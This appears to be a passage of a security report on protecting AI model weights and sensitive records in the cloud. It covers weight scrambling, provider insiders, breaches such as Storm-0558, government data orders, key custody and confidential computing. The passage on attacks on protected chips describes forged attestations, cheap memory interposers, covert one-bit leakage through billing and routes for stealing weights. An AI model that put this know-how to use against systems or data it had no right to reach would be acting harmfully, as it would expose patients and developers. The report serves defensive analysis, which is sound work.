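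Serving software normally stores weights in long, orderly blocks, so a thief can tell which piece follows which. CloakLM breaks up this order in three ways:

1. It fills the connection between the main processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows copying.
2. It loads the model's layers in random order.
3. It scatters the weights across GPU memory in two-megabyte pages, and can reshuffle them while the model runs.

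The serving software keeps a map of where each piece of the model is, so the model still gives the same answers, but a thief gets all the pieces without the map.

On an unprotected system, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time, because the 32 pages holding that data can be arranged in more than 10³⁵ orders. The extra traffic also lengthened the 45-second copy to more than eight minutes, a small obstacle compared with finding the right order.

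The researchers measured no slowdown in ordinary answers. Loading the model took an extra 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. If that trend held, a one-terabyte model might take about 18 minutes longer to load. A reshuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and performance stayed stable when the system reshuffled every 1,500 steps of text generation. If each step took 30 milliseconds, these pauses would take up about 3% of the machine's time.

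The tests differed greatly from a frontier deployment. The largest model had 30 billion parameters and ran on two GPUs. The researchers had no device for tapping the connection, so they simulated that attack on a small classifier. They say they aim to make rebuilding a stolen model cost more than training an equivalent one, but an eight-hour test can't establish that.

A cleverer thief might match pages to each other instead of trying every order. The numbers inside each page stay readable, and pages from the same part of a model may be similar enough for this to work. The defence looks weakest for a fine-tuned open model, because the thief can download the original and use it as a guide to the page order. Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may find ways around their method.

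Scrambling also suits weights much better than records, because a small part of a model is nearly worthless alone, while a patient's whole medical history can fit on one two-megabyte page. CloakLM moves only the weights, so a thief who copied the GPU's memory could still search it for traces of what users had typed.

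## The cloud provider: its staff, its own breaches and government orders

A cloud provider runs the machines, the control plane and usually the service that holds the encryption keys. Whoever controls these can often read a customer's files without stealing a password or renting space on the same computer.

### Three threats from the provider's side

A dishonest employee of the provider misuses the access their job gives them. An intruder breaks into the provider's systems from outside, perhaps through an employee's account. The provider itself hands over the data under a government order, and its staff obey the law of the country that issued the order.

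Dishonest staff, breaches of the provider and government orders require different defenses. Requiring two engineers to approve every access hinders a dishonest employee, but it doesn't stop the provider from complying with an order its lawyers have accepted. A hospital that moves to a provider in its own country may escape a foreign order, but the new provider could be easier to break into.

The best-known cases of dishonest staff come from consumer services. In 2010 Google confirmed it had fired an engineer for breaking its privacy rules, after reports that he had looked into teenagers' accounts. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which wanted details of its critics' accounts. Both men needed only a few people's records, whereas an engineer who wanted frontier weights would have to find the right machines and then move terabytes across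 a network that his colleagues monitor.

Some cases are harder to classify. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the expertise to recognise harmful ones. ProPublica described a risk rather than a known theft, and Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. If the Chinese state had forced one of these engineers to copy data, the case would have involved both insider theft and a government order.

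### The stolen Microsoft signing key

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system checks the password and issues a token signed with a secret key. The email service then checks only the signature, so anyone with the key can make a working token for any account that accepts it.

In 2023 Storm-0558, an espionage group linked to China, did this with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the work of a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes how several failures combined:

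1. Microsoft meant to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. It replaced keys of this type by hand, stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process, and had no alert for old keys.
2. Storm-0558 obtained the key in a way that Microsoft could not establish.
3. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had not updated the software that should have told consumer and business keys apart, so business mailboxes accepted it too.
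4. From May 2023 the group used forged tokens to read email.

The key could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The group targeted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It read the mail of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the intrusion in June through an alert its security team had written for unusual entries in a log of mailbox access. The log came with a premium licence. The Commerce Department had not bought that licence, so Microsoft had no past logs of this kind to give it. Microsoft normally kept its own logs for 30 days, so the intrusion may have started earlier than its records show.

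Neither strong passwords nor encryption of the stored mail would have helped the victims, because the email service treated the thieves as the mailboxes' owners.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including that an insider took it when it was created, but found no evidence of an insider. In September 2023, Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It never found a dump containing the key, and corrected the announcement only in March 2024.

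Microsoft suspects a link to an intrusion in 2021. Storm-0558 compromised the device of an engineer from a company Microsoft had recently bought, captured a login token and reused it to enter Microsoft's corporate network. The intruder would have looked like an employee to a system that checked only the token, so investigators can't assume that an employee was responsible because the employee's account appears in the logs.

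The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the theft, and that other major providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. The Board based this comparison partly on interviews with those providers, so it is better evidence of Microsoft's failings than of the other providers' safety. The thieves took email, but the stolen key could also have given them access to other applications that trusted it. A stolen key that signed credentials for programs could be just as dangerous to an AI developer, since a thief could use it to pose as the program that loads the model weights.

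### Other breaches and what counts as one

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a group the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had read sensitive corporate email. The group got in by guessing the password of an old test account, and later reached source code and internal systems. Microsoft had made the same kind of mistake as Snowflake's customers, leaving an account poorly protected.

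Providers and their critics sometimes disagree about whether a breach happened. In March 2025 a hacker offered six million records he said came from Oracle's cloud. Oracle denied any breach of Oracle Cloud, then told customers that someone had taken usernames from two outdated servers. It said the passwords on those servers were encrypted or hashed (scrambled in a way that is hard to reverse). Techzine's *Oracle confirms data breach via outdated servers, denies cloud breach* cites the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who called the denial wordplay because Oracle had renamed its older cloud "Oracle Classic". Oracle told some customers that the affected system was last used in 2017, but the hacker gave journalists data from late 2024.

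SC Media's *The Oracle Breach* (2025) lists cryptographic key files among the reportedly stolen material. A customer whose keys might have leaked needs to replace them quickly, regardless of how the provider describes the affected servers.

An organisation can also be both a provider and a tenant. The US Air Force is a customer of Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google, and combines their services in its Cloud One platform. It acts as the provider for the dozens of military applications that run there, so one flaw in its management software puts them all at risk. ABP Live's *US Air Force’s Major Cloud Platform Hacked* relays a Reuters report that intruders used a software flaw to reach the platform's control plane. Reuters could not establish whether they stole data, and its sources did not allege a break-in at any of the four companies.

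In October 2026, attackers took over two accounts at Qubole, which analyses other companies' data on AWS, and used them to enter dozens of customers' AWS environments and download files, according to Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii*. Some of the permissions they used had been idle but still worked. Amazon's systems accepted valid credentials from a supplier that the victims had once approved, so the attack resembles the Salesloft theft more than a breach of the cloud provider.

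### What the CLOUD Act allows

In 2013 American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not reach them. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty* explains that providers under US jurisdiction can now be required to produce data in their "possession, custody or control" wherever they store it, though the authorities must follow a legal process. Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers ordered by foreign courts, so a provider may face conflicting duties.

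On June 10, 2025, French senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that US authorities would never receive French citizens' data without French consent. According to Heise's *Not sovereign*, the question concerned data from a purchasing body that serves schools and town halls. PPC Land reports that Carniaux could not give that guarantee. ActuIA quotes the testimony as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

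In May 2026, Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, gave another French inquiry a fuller defence of the company. She testified under oath that a demand for content requires a judge and probable cause to expect evidence of a serious crime, and that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Her statement about past disclosures is consistent with Carniaux's answer, which was about the future.

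De Bilbao also said that Microsoft never hands over its customers' encryption keys. But a provider that can use a key could decrypt the data and hand that over instead.

The Swiss lawyer Kunz (2026), in *Cloud Usage And Digital Sovereignty*, argues that the CLOUD Act gives American authorities no direct access to data abroad, and that ordinary administrative files rarely interest them. This is reassuring about most records, but a diplomat's psychiatric file may well interest them. Another relevant law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, has let American agencies collect foreigners' communications from providers without a separate warrant for each target.

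The US government is campaigning against foreign rules based on these fears. According to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable on November 23, 2026 telling diplomats to stress judicial review and other safeguards. He contrasted the Act with Chinese law, which he said requires companies to hand over data without any effective right of appeal. He was also defending American commercial interests, since he objected in the cable to rules that exclude American companies from contracts.

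A government order could in principle cover model weights as well as records. Azure's catalogue includes models from the French developer Mistral, so an American company may hold copies of a European developer's weights. But a criminal investigator needs evidence, which a patient's messages might contain but model weights probably would not. A government that wanted the weights for its own use would probably need a different legal power.

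### What sovereign clouds change

A sovereign cloud is a service designed to keep data under the control of a particular country or region, and some are owned by American companies. Blocks and Files' *Data sovereignty in focus as Europe scrutinizes US cloud influence* (2025) describes AWS's European version as separate infrastructure inside the EU, run by EU residents. Microsoft promises that European staff control access to its Sovereign Public Cloud and that customers control encryption, according to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. These measures make it harder for US employees to read European customers' data. But the parent companies are still American, and a court could find that they control the data.

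France has gone further, with French companies controlling clouds that run on American technology. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software. Microsoft testified that it has no ownership stake in Bleu or operational control over it, and that Bleu's services have no physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud. The defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology and gives Google a non-voting observer's seat. In December 2025 S3NS qualified under SecNumCloud, France's security certification for sensitive data, but the qualification doesn't cover its hosted software.

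An American order to Microsoft or Google would be much less useful for obtaining data held by Bleu or S3NS, because the American companies should not have that data. If Bleu uses its own signing keys, a key stolen from Microsoft's public cloud should not work there. But Bleu and S3NS still depend on American software, which may contain flaws or be altered by a tampered update. They also have to guard against their own staff, and French authorities can issue orders to French companies.

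The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four levels of assurance for public bodies. Sky News Arabia's *وزير خارجية أميركا يوجه الدبلوماسيين للدفاع عن قانون "كلاود* reports that the lowest would require data to stay in the EU, and stricter ones would cover the provider's ownership and independence from other states.

The Netherlands has blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which supports the Dutch national login system. There is no public evidence of an American attempt to get the system's data, according to Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus*. Atlantic Council's *Cloudbusting* argues that governments should start from criteria that verifiably improve security, rather than from location. That is sound advice against intruders, who can attack from anywhere, but passing a technical audit doesn't change which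 courts have power over a company.

### Who holds the keys

Cloud services usually encrypt a file with a data key and then encrypt that data key with a master key. To open the file, a service sends a request to the system holding the master key to decrypt the data key. An attacker who can make this request can get the data key without seeing the master key.

By default, the provider creates, stores and uses the master key. Someone who steals a disk can't read the data on it, but the provider's systems still control decryption.

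A customer can instead manage the master key inside the provider's key service. The customer decides which accounts may use the key, can see a log of its use and can disable it. AWS says its employees cannot extract such keys from the hardware that stores them. The provider still runs the software that checks whether a request is genuine.

AWS and Google also let customers keep the master key on equipment outside the cloud, and some of Google's European arrangements put an outside partner in charge of the keys. The cloud service must send a request to the outside system to unlock a data key, and the customer or partner can refuse. If they approve it, the data key and the decrypted file are then in the memory of the provider's servers.

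A customer who never needs the cloud to process a file can encrypt it before uploading it and keep the key. The table shows who can still get plain text under each arrangement, assuming the employee or intruder has got past the provider's internal controls.

| Location of master key | Dishonest employee | Intruder at the provider | Government order to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the provider | Can have files decrypted | Can have files decrypted | Provider can decrypt and hand over |
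| In the provider's system, managed by the customer | Same while the key is active, but may leave a log entry | Same while the key is active | Provider can probably decrypt while the key is active |
| Outside the provider | Can read data in use | Can read data in use, or pose as a user | Provider can hand over data in use; stored files need the keyholder's help |
| With the customer, who encrypts before upload | Cannot decrypt | Cannot decrypt | Provider can hand over only encrypted files |

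Storm-0558's method would have worked under the first three arrangements, because a forged token makes the request look like the user's own. An outside keyholder would therefore have approved it. But the keyholder can shut off access to stored files without the provider's help, which would help a customer who learned of a breach before the provider had fixed it.

External keys can also slow bulk theft of records. If every patient's file had its own data key and the keyholder allowed 1,000 unlocking requests an hour, a thief would need about 42 days to open a million files. But many databases use one key for everything, so a single request would open every file. A weights file may also have only one data key, but programs load weights much less often than doctors open charts, so a person could review each request if the developer rarely started new machines.

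### Limits on the provider's staff

Amazon says its newer servers, built on a design called Nitro, give its staff no way to log in to the host machine or read a customer's memory. Amazon hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and in 2023 the firm reported no gaps that would undermine these claims. A design review can't show that every machine in service matches the design. Nitro also offers less protection for managed services, where Amazon's service team runs the software that processes the customer's data.

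Under Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer needs the customer's approval to access data during a support case. It does not cover some emergencies or legal demands, so it restricts staff but does not protect data from governments. Google's Access Transparency gives customers a log of staff access to their data, with reasons. A hospital can question a suspicious entry, but has no independent way to detect access that Google failed to record.

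Governments can check more than most customers can. Microsoft told the Assemblée nationale that France's cybersecurity agency has read-only access to some of its source code. The agency can look for backdoors in that code, but it would also have to establish that Microsoft's data centres run the same code. Certification also has limits. After Storm-0558, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that the US government's cloud authorisation programme carry out special reviews after especially serious incidents, rather than rely on its existing process.

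### When the provider builds competing models

AI developers often compete with their cloud provider, which hospitals rarely do. Anthropic, for example, competes with Amazon and Google, which also own shares in it. Microsoft trains its own models and received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

Amazon's Bedrock team controls the accounts that hold model developers' weights, including those of companies that compete with Amazon, and the developers cannot enter these accounts. A developer would want a barrier between that team and Amazon's own model builders, with an outside auditor to check it. Contracts may require this, but they are largely confidential.

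Stealing a tenant's weights looks like a bad financial risk for a provider as a company. Suppose Amazon could save $5 billion by copying Claude, but would lose Anthropic's $110 billion commitment if the theft were discovered. If 30% of that commitment were profit, the theft would lose money on average once the chance of discovery passed about 15%. The saving and the profit margin are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the other customers who would leave and the fall in value of Amazon's own shares in Anthropic.

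An individual manager or engineer might decide differently, since a stolen idea could help his career while his employer bore most of the risk. He might not need the weights. Even if the weights file is encrypted, a provider's engineers may learn how a model is built while helping it run efficiently on the provider's chips, and the provider can see how much computing power its tenant uses.

### "We encrypt everything, so the provider cannot read it"

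This claim is true only if all of the following are true:

1. Every copy of the data is encrypted.
2. The provider does not hold the key.
3. The provider cannot get the key used without the customer's consent.
4. The data stays encrypted while the provider's machines work on it.
5. The provider cannot change the software that makes the other statements true.

Copies of data in logs and name fields are often left unencrypted, and the provider can always see how large a file is and when someone opens it. By default, the provider also holds the encryption key. The customer can keep the key outside the provider's systems instead, but must still consent in advance to its use for the service to run.

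An ordinary database or AI model has to work on unencrypted data. Even with confidential computing, a provider that controls software updates might release one that weakens the protection, because a government ordered it to or because an intruder tampered with the update.

A hospital's backup can meet all five conditions if the hospital encrypts the files with its own software and keeps the key. The provider would then learn little more than the size of the backup and when it is accessed. The hospital's working database fails the fourth condition whenever a doctor opens a chart, and a model that answers customers fails it for as long as the service runs.

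## Keeping data encrypted while it is processed

Confidential computing uses hardware-protected memory to hide data from the cloud provider even while the provider's machines are processing it, which ordinary encryption cannot do. If the protection holds, a hospital or an AI developer can rent a computer without having to trust the company that owns it.

The processor decrypts data as it reads from memory, computes on it unencrypted, and encrypts it again as it writes back. The hypervisor, or a person who taps the memory modules, should therefore get only encrypted data. A dedicated host does not protect data from the provider in this way.

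### From a locked machine to an encrypted answer

A typical job takes six steps:

1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its own SEV-SNP. Intel also has SGX, which protects a single program.
2. The processor measures the software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
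3. The processor signs the fingerprint and its own firmware version with a key that only a genuine chip should have. This signed statement is the attestation, and anyone can check it against the chip maker's certificate.
4. The data's owner compares the fingerprint with the one it has approved. If they match, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine.
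5. The program decrypts the data and does its work.
6. The program encrypts the answer for its recipient before sending it out.

An AI model also needs a protected GPU. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the GPU encrypts its traffic with the processor and with other GPUs. *C8s* (2026), a design for running many protected machines together, explains that such a GPU works only alongside a processor with its own protection, which anchors the attestation for both. *PAL*M* (2026) describes how the protected machine must also get a signed report of the GPU's configuration from the GPU before trusting it.

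Sources disagree on whether data and model weights are encrypted in GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes them as encrypted. Jain and colleagues describe them as plain text behind access controls, which stop other programs but not a probe on the memory itself. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not test security, so a developer should probably assume the data and weights are in plain text.

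Attestation establishes which code a particular chip has loaded, but not whether the code is safe or whose building the chip is in. It is easy to confuse with a login, which establishes who is making a request, or with a security certificate, which records that an auditor once inspected a company.

### A hospital, a developer and a rented machine

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, and a developer has a model that finds tumours. The hospital won't give the developer the scans, and the developer won't give the hospital the model's weights, so they agree to use a cloud provider's machine.

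The hospital and the developer first agree on a program that loads the weights, reads the scans, sends the findings to the hospital and deletes the scans. Each independently computes the program's fingerprint. When the rented machine's attestation matches that fingerprint, the hospital releases the key to the scans to the machine and the developer releases the key to the weights, without either receiving the other's key.

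| Party | Can learn | Should not be able to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its own scans, the findings, the program | The weights |
| Developer | The program, the number of scans to charge for | The scans and findings |
| Cloud provider | The size and timing of the traffic, the computing power used | The scans, findings, weights and keys |

The hospital still learns something about the model from the model's findings, and with enough of them it could train a copy by distillation. Confidential computing can't prevent this, because the hospital pays for the findings and has to receive them. The developer would have to limit how many scans the hospital can submit.

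The developer's bill could leak patients' data. If the program sends a separate bill for each scan, a dishonest programmer could hide one bit in it, for instance by making the amount odd or even. With one bit per scan, the developer could learn which patients have tumours. Stealing a terabyte of weights the same way would take eight trillion bills. Billing a single monthly total instead would remove most of the risk to patients.

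The hospital therefore needs to read the program before approving it. The developer may object, since the code could reveal how the model is built. They could hire an auditor to read it instead, but they would then have to trust the auditor.

### What the provider's exclusion depends on

Sellers of confidential computing often claim that it removes the provider from the circle of trust. This is true only if four premises hold:

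1. The chip keeps its secrets.
2. The attestation is genuine.
3. The approved code does not leak.
4. The chip maker is honest.

If any of them fails, the provider, or an intruder in its systems, may be able to read both the scans and the weights.

### Attacks on protected chips

Researchers have broken the protection of the main server chips several times since 2025. Three attacks published in October 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. The board for Battering RAM costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. WireTap cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and extracted a key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the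 method to newer servers with DDR5 memory, also for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

More attacks followed in 2026, and most of them needed no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) used only software to extract the root secret from Milan, AMD's first generation of chips with SEV-SNP. The attack in *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) reads and changes the memory of protected machines by misdirecting traffic inside the processor, and Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* describes four other attacks, called StackWarp, DDRop, Mior and Skyfall.

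| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | Physical, plus control of the host's software | Under €50 | Exposed data protected by Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers |
| WireTap, October 2025 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestations; extracted signing keys from an AMD-protected machine |
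| StackWarp, January 2026 | Control of the host's software | None | Ran code inside AMD-protected machines |
| Shen and Qin's attack, May 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | None | Forged attestations for any firmware version on AMD Milan |
| Fabricked, 2026 | Control of the host's software | None | Read and changed AMD-protected memory; forged attestations |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical access, plus control of the host's software | Under $200 | Broke the memory protection of Intel TDX, Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
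| Mior and Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor; Mior also needs the BIOS, the machine's startup firmware | None | Read AMD-protected memory; Mior also changed it and forged attestations |

All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers, but they are plausible outside the laboratory. A hobbyist could afford the equipment, and anyone who takes over a cloud's hypervisor already has most of the access that the software attacks need.

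TEE.fail and Battering RAM both exploit the fact that the processor encrypts memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone who watches the memory for long enough can learn which encrypted text stands for which data. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers varied the encryption at every write. Chuang and colleagues trace the loss of this variation to the increase in protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

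Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated a software update can't repair the encryption in current processors. They expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, also considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

### "Physical access is outside our threat model"

Chip makers reply that they never promised to stop someone who can open the server. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. The position has some logic, because data centres have guards, cameras and locked cages, and a chip that resisted every possible probe would cost more and run more slowly.

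The cloud provider employs the guards and holds the keys to the server cages, so a customer who buys confidential computing to keep the provider out is worried about people who can open the server. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that such protection is supposed to withstand physical access. The poster for *TEE.fail* concludes that users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

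The objection is strongest when the attacker is the provider itself. TEE.fail requires both physical access to the memory module and control of the operating system. A provider can assign these to different employees, so that one dishonest technician would need help from an accomplice or an intruder. But a provider that decides to read the data, or obeys a government order to do so, can combine them. RAND's score of 1 for breaking hardware protection at OC3 therefore looks too low for insiders at the provider, who already have access that an outside gang would struggle to get.

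Unlike physical attacks, software attacks by a malicious host fall within AMD's threat model. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* announces fixes for one such attack, StackWarp. AMD has also once fixed a flaw outside its threat model, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, that an attacker could exploit only with physical access. A chip maker may therefore fix a flaw it considers out of scope, but customers can't count on it.

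Fixes also take time to reach servers. AMD listed firmware for Mior dated August 12, 2026, but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December, a month after the researchers published their findings. In the meantime, customers could do little except move their data or trust the provider.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft of requirements for RAND's highest security level, says that the memory isolation and code verification of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected CPU rather than on the GPU. It also says that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A thief who breaks the Intel or AMD CPU may therefore get the weights without attacking NVIDIA's hardware. The draft calls for AI chips that can block the host's access on their own, but warns that such features take years to develop.

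### Whether the attestation is genuine

A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than a stolen file because it lets a thief impersonate a protected machine. Chuang and colleagues could use a key from one Intel processor to sign false attestation reports on any computer. They also ran AI workloads with no protection and passed the check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

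In the hospital example, the thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key and use it to answer the hospital's request for an attestation. The hospital would see the right fingerprint and send him the key to the scans, and the developer would send him the key to the weights. He would still have to divert their connections to his machine, which is hard for a stranger but much easier for someone with access to the provider's control plane.

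Forged attestation reports can also hide missing updates. The firmware version in the report is a customer's main evidence that the provider has installed a fix. On Milan chips, Shen and Qin could forge a report for any version, so a fully exposed machine could appear up to date. A customer can probably avoid this by refusing to release keys to Milan chips.

Sakurai proposes that the organisation running the machines vouch for them by signing a certificate for the unique identifier of each chip it owns. The customer then checks that the chip in the attestation has such a certificate. This extra check took about five milliseconds in tests. AMD and Intel have similar schemes for their own chips, while Sakurai's also covers Arm's design.

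This remedy would stop a thief who uses a server in his garage, but not anyone who has physical access to the provider's machines. Sakurai excludes such attackers and leaves physical security to the organisation. A hospital that adopts the remedy must again trust the provider's guards, although it may still avoid trusting the provider's hypervisor and remote administrators.

### Whether the approved code leaks

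A fingerprint identifies a program but does not show whether it is safe. If the approved program writes patients' names to an unencrypted log, the attestation will still match and the names will leak. Attestation also does not detect security flaws that the reviewers missed.

Operations that are harmless on their own can leak data when combined. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and state that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. For example, a program might have permission to copy weights into a working area and to send the contents of that area to another machine. A reviewer who approves the two operations separately could miss that together they export the model.

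The provider can also watch how the program behaves from outside the protected memory. The research tool TDXRay traces which parts of memory an Intel-protected machine uses, and SNPeek does comparable work on AMD chips. In its notice *TDXRay*, AMD places such techniques outside its threat model and advises programmers to use constant-time algorithms, whose timing and memory use do not depend on secret data. In its notice *SNPeek*, AMD points to added protections in its newer Zen 5 processors, though most of the responsibility stays with the customer's programmers.

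Records are more exposed than weights to an attacker who can see which memory addresses a program uses. A program that looks up a diagnosis in a table reads a different address for each diagnosis, so the pattern might reveal a patient's illness. Much of the work of running a model is multiplying by the same weights in the same order, which should reveal little about their values.

Every update changes the program's fingerprint, so if the developer updates it weekly, the hospital has to either approve 52 versions a year or agree in advance to accept anything the developer signs. Many customers would find the second option easier, but a disloyal employee of the developer could then sign a version that copies the scans.

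### Whether the chip maker is honest

The attestation chain ends in a certificate from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Sakurai notes that the chip maker knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. A dishonest chip maker could therefore certify a fake machine as genuine, and a government might order it to. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a French hospital that fears American orders to its cloud provider would still depend on a company that could receive such orders.

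There is no public evidence that a chip maker has certified a fake machine as genuine. A chip maker that did so would usually need the cloud provider's help to steal anything, because it has no access to the customer's traffic or to the server. The provider, in turn, lacks the chip maker's signing key. Confidential computing can therefore mean that a theft one company could have committed alone now requires two, which is a real improvement, although the customer still has to trust somebody.

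The four premises also fail in different ways. A dishonest chip maker would be disastrous for every customer at once, but looks unlikely. Code that leaks data is common, but each leak affects one application, and the application's owner can fix it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 most weakens the premise that the chip's secrets stay protected, because the attacks are cheap and some have no complete fix. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious administrator or another tenant, less well against an intruder who controls the hypervisor, and poorly against a provider determined to read the data.

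### Apple, Google and Anthropic

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it. Apple lists the fingerprints of that software in a public log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. The servers don't have the remote login tools that staff could use to look at a request. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it harder to direct one person's requests to a compromised server.

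Apple also took physical attacks more seriously than most sellers of confidential computing. It photographs the servers' components in high resolution before sealing them and installs a switch that detects tampering. But Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the servers, so users have no separate chip maker to act as a check on Apple. They rely largely on the public log instead, which makes it hard for Apple to run altered software without leaving evidence.

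Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, is a similar service that runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and found a timing side channel in the part that hides users' network addresses. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once. Both companies built these services to keep users' data from their own staff, not to protect weights from an outside cloud provider.

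A June 2025 research paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, covers the protection of both user data and model weights. In its design for confidential inference, the user's prompt stays encrypted until it reaches a protected machine, and the owner of the weights releases the key only after checking that machine's attestation. The paper considers both AI chips with built-in protection and ordinary chips attached to a protected processor. The second arrangement could suit a developer that uses several makes of chip, as Anthropic does, but data loses some of its protection when it moves to the ordinary chip. The paper describes design principles and risks, so it is not evidence that Anthropic serves Claude this way.

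### How much slower it is

Asad and Grunseid ran the same AI workloads with and without protection on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low overhead, but they changed only the protection between runs and report that NVIDIA found similar results.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Serving a large model on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
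| Serving it on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Serving with standard, unadjusted software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from the instructions that the CPU sends to the GPU. Each one takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection. In one test, a step with about 181 separate instructions took 2.41 times as long as without protection. Bundling the instructions together reduced this to 1.04 times. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data, which they have to encrypt.

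A developer whose machines run 3% slower with this protection needs about 3% more of them to serve the same customers, but one whose machines run 40% slower needs about two-thirds more. Jain and colleagues cite delays of 10–20% and conclude that most AI models run without the protection. The newer measurements make cost a weaker excuse for going without it, at least for a company with engineers who can adjust the software.

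These tests don't settle the question for frontier models. The largest model served had 397 billion parameters and ran on one server, while a frontier model may need several servers that exchange data over a network. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers and expect protection to be structurally harder in that setting. They also left out the time needed for attestation and startup. Loading the weights should not be a serious obstacle. Data reached each GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second, so eight GPUs that each loaded an eighth of a one-terabyte model would take about 13 seconds.

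### Computing without decrypting at all

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer without the key. A provider that opened the server, replaced the hypervisor and probed the memory would still see only encrypted data, so none of the attacks on protected chips would expose the original data.

The obstacle is speed. In results reported in 2024, THOR, a system for running language models on encrypted data, took 10 minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens, or pieces of text, with BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters. An ordinary GPU can do the same work on unencrypted data in a few milliseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster. At that ratio, an answer that now takes 10 seconds would take more than 11 days, and about 17 minutes even after a thousandfold improvement.

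Homomorphic encryption also usually protects the hospital's scans but not the developer's weights. In the common arrangement, the hospital encrypts its scans, and the cloud machine processes them using unencrypted weights. The provider would learn nothing about the patients but could copy the model. The developer could prevent this by running the model on its own machines, but it would then no longer be using the cloud.

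## How fast stolen weights can leave a data centre

A thief who defeats the protections on a chip still has to get the files out of the data centre. Records are small enough to move easily, but frontier weights take up terabytes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a partial copy of the weights is worth far less to a thief than a complete one.

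### What an egress limit guarantees

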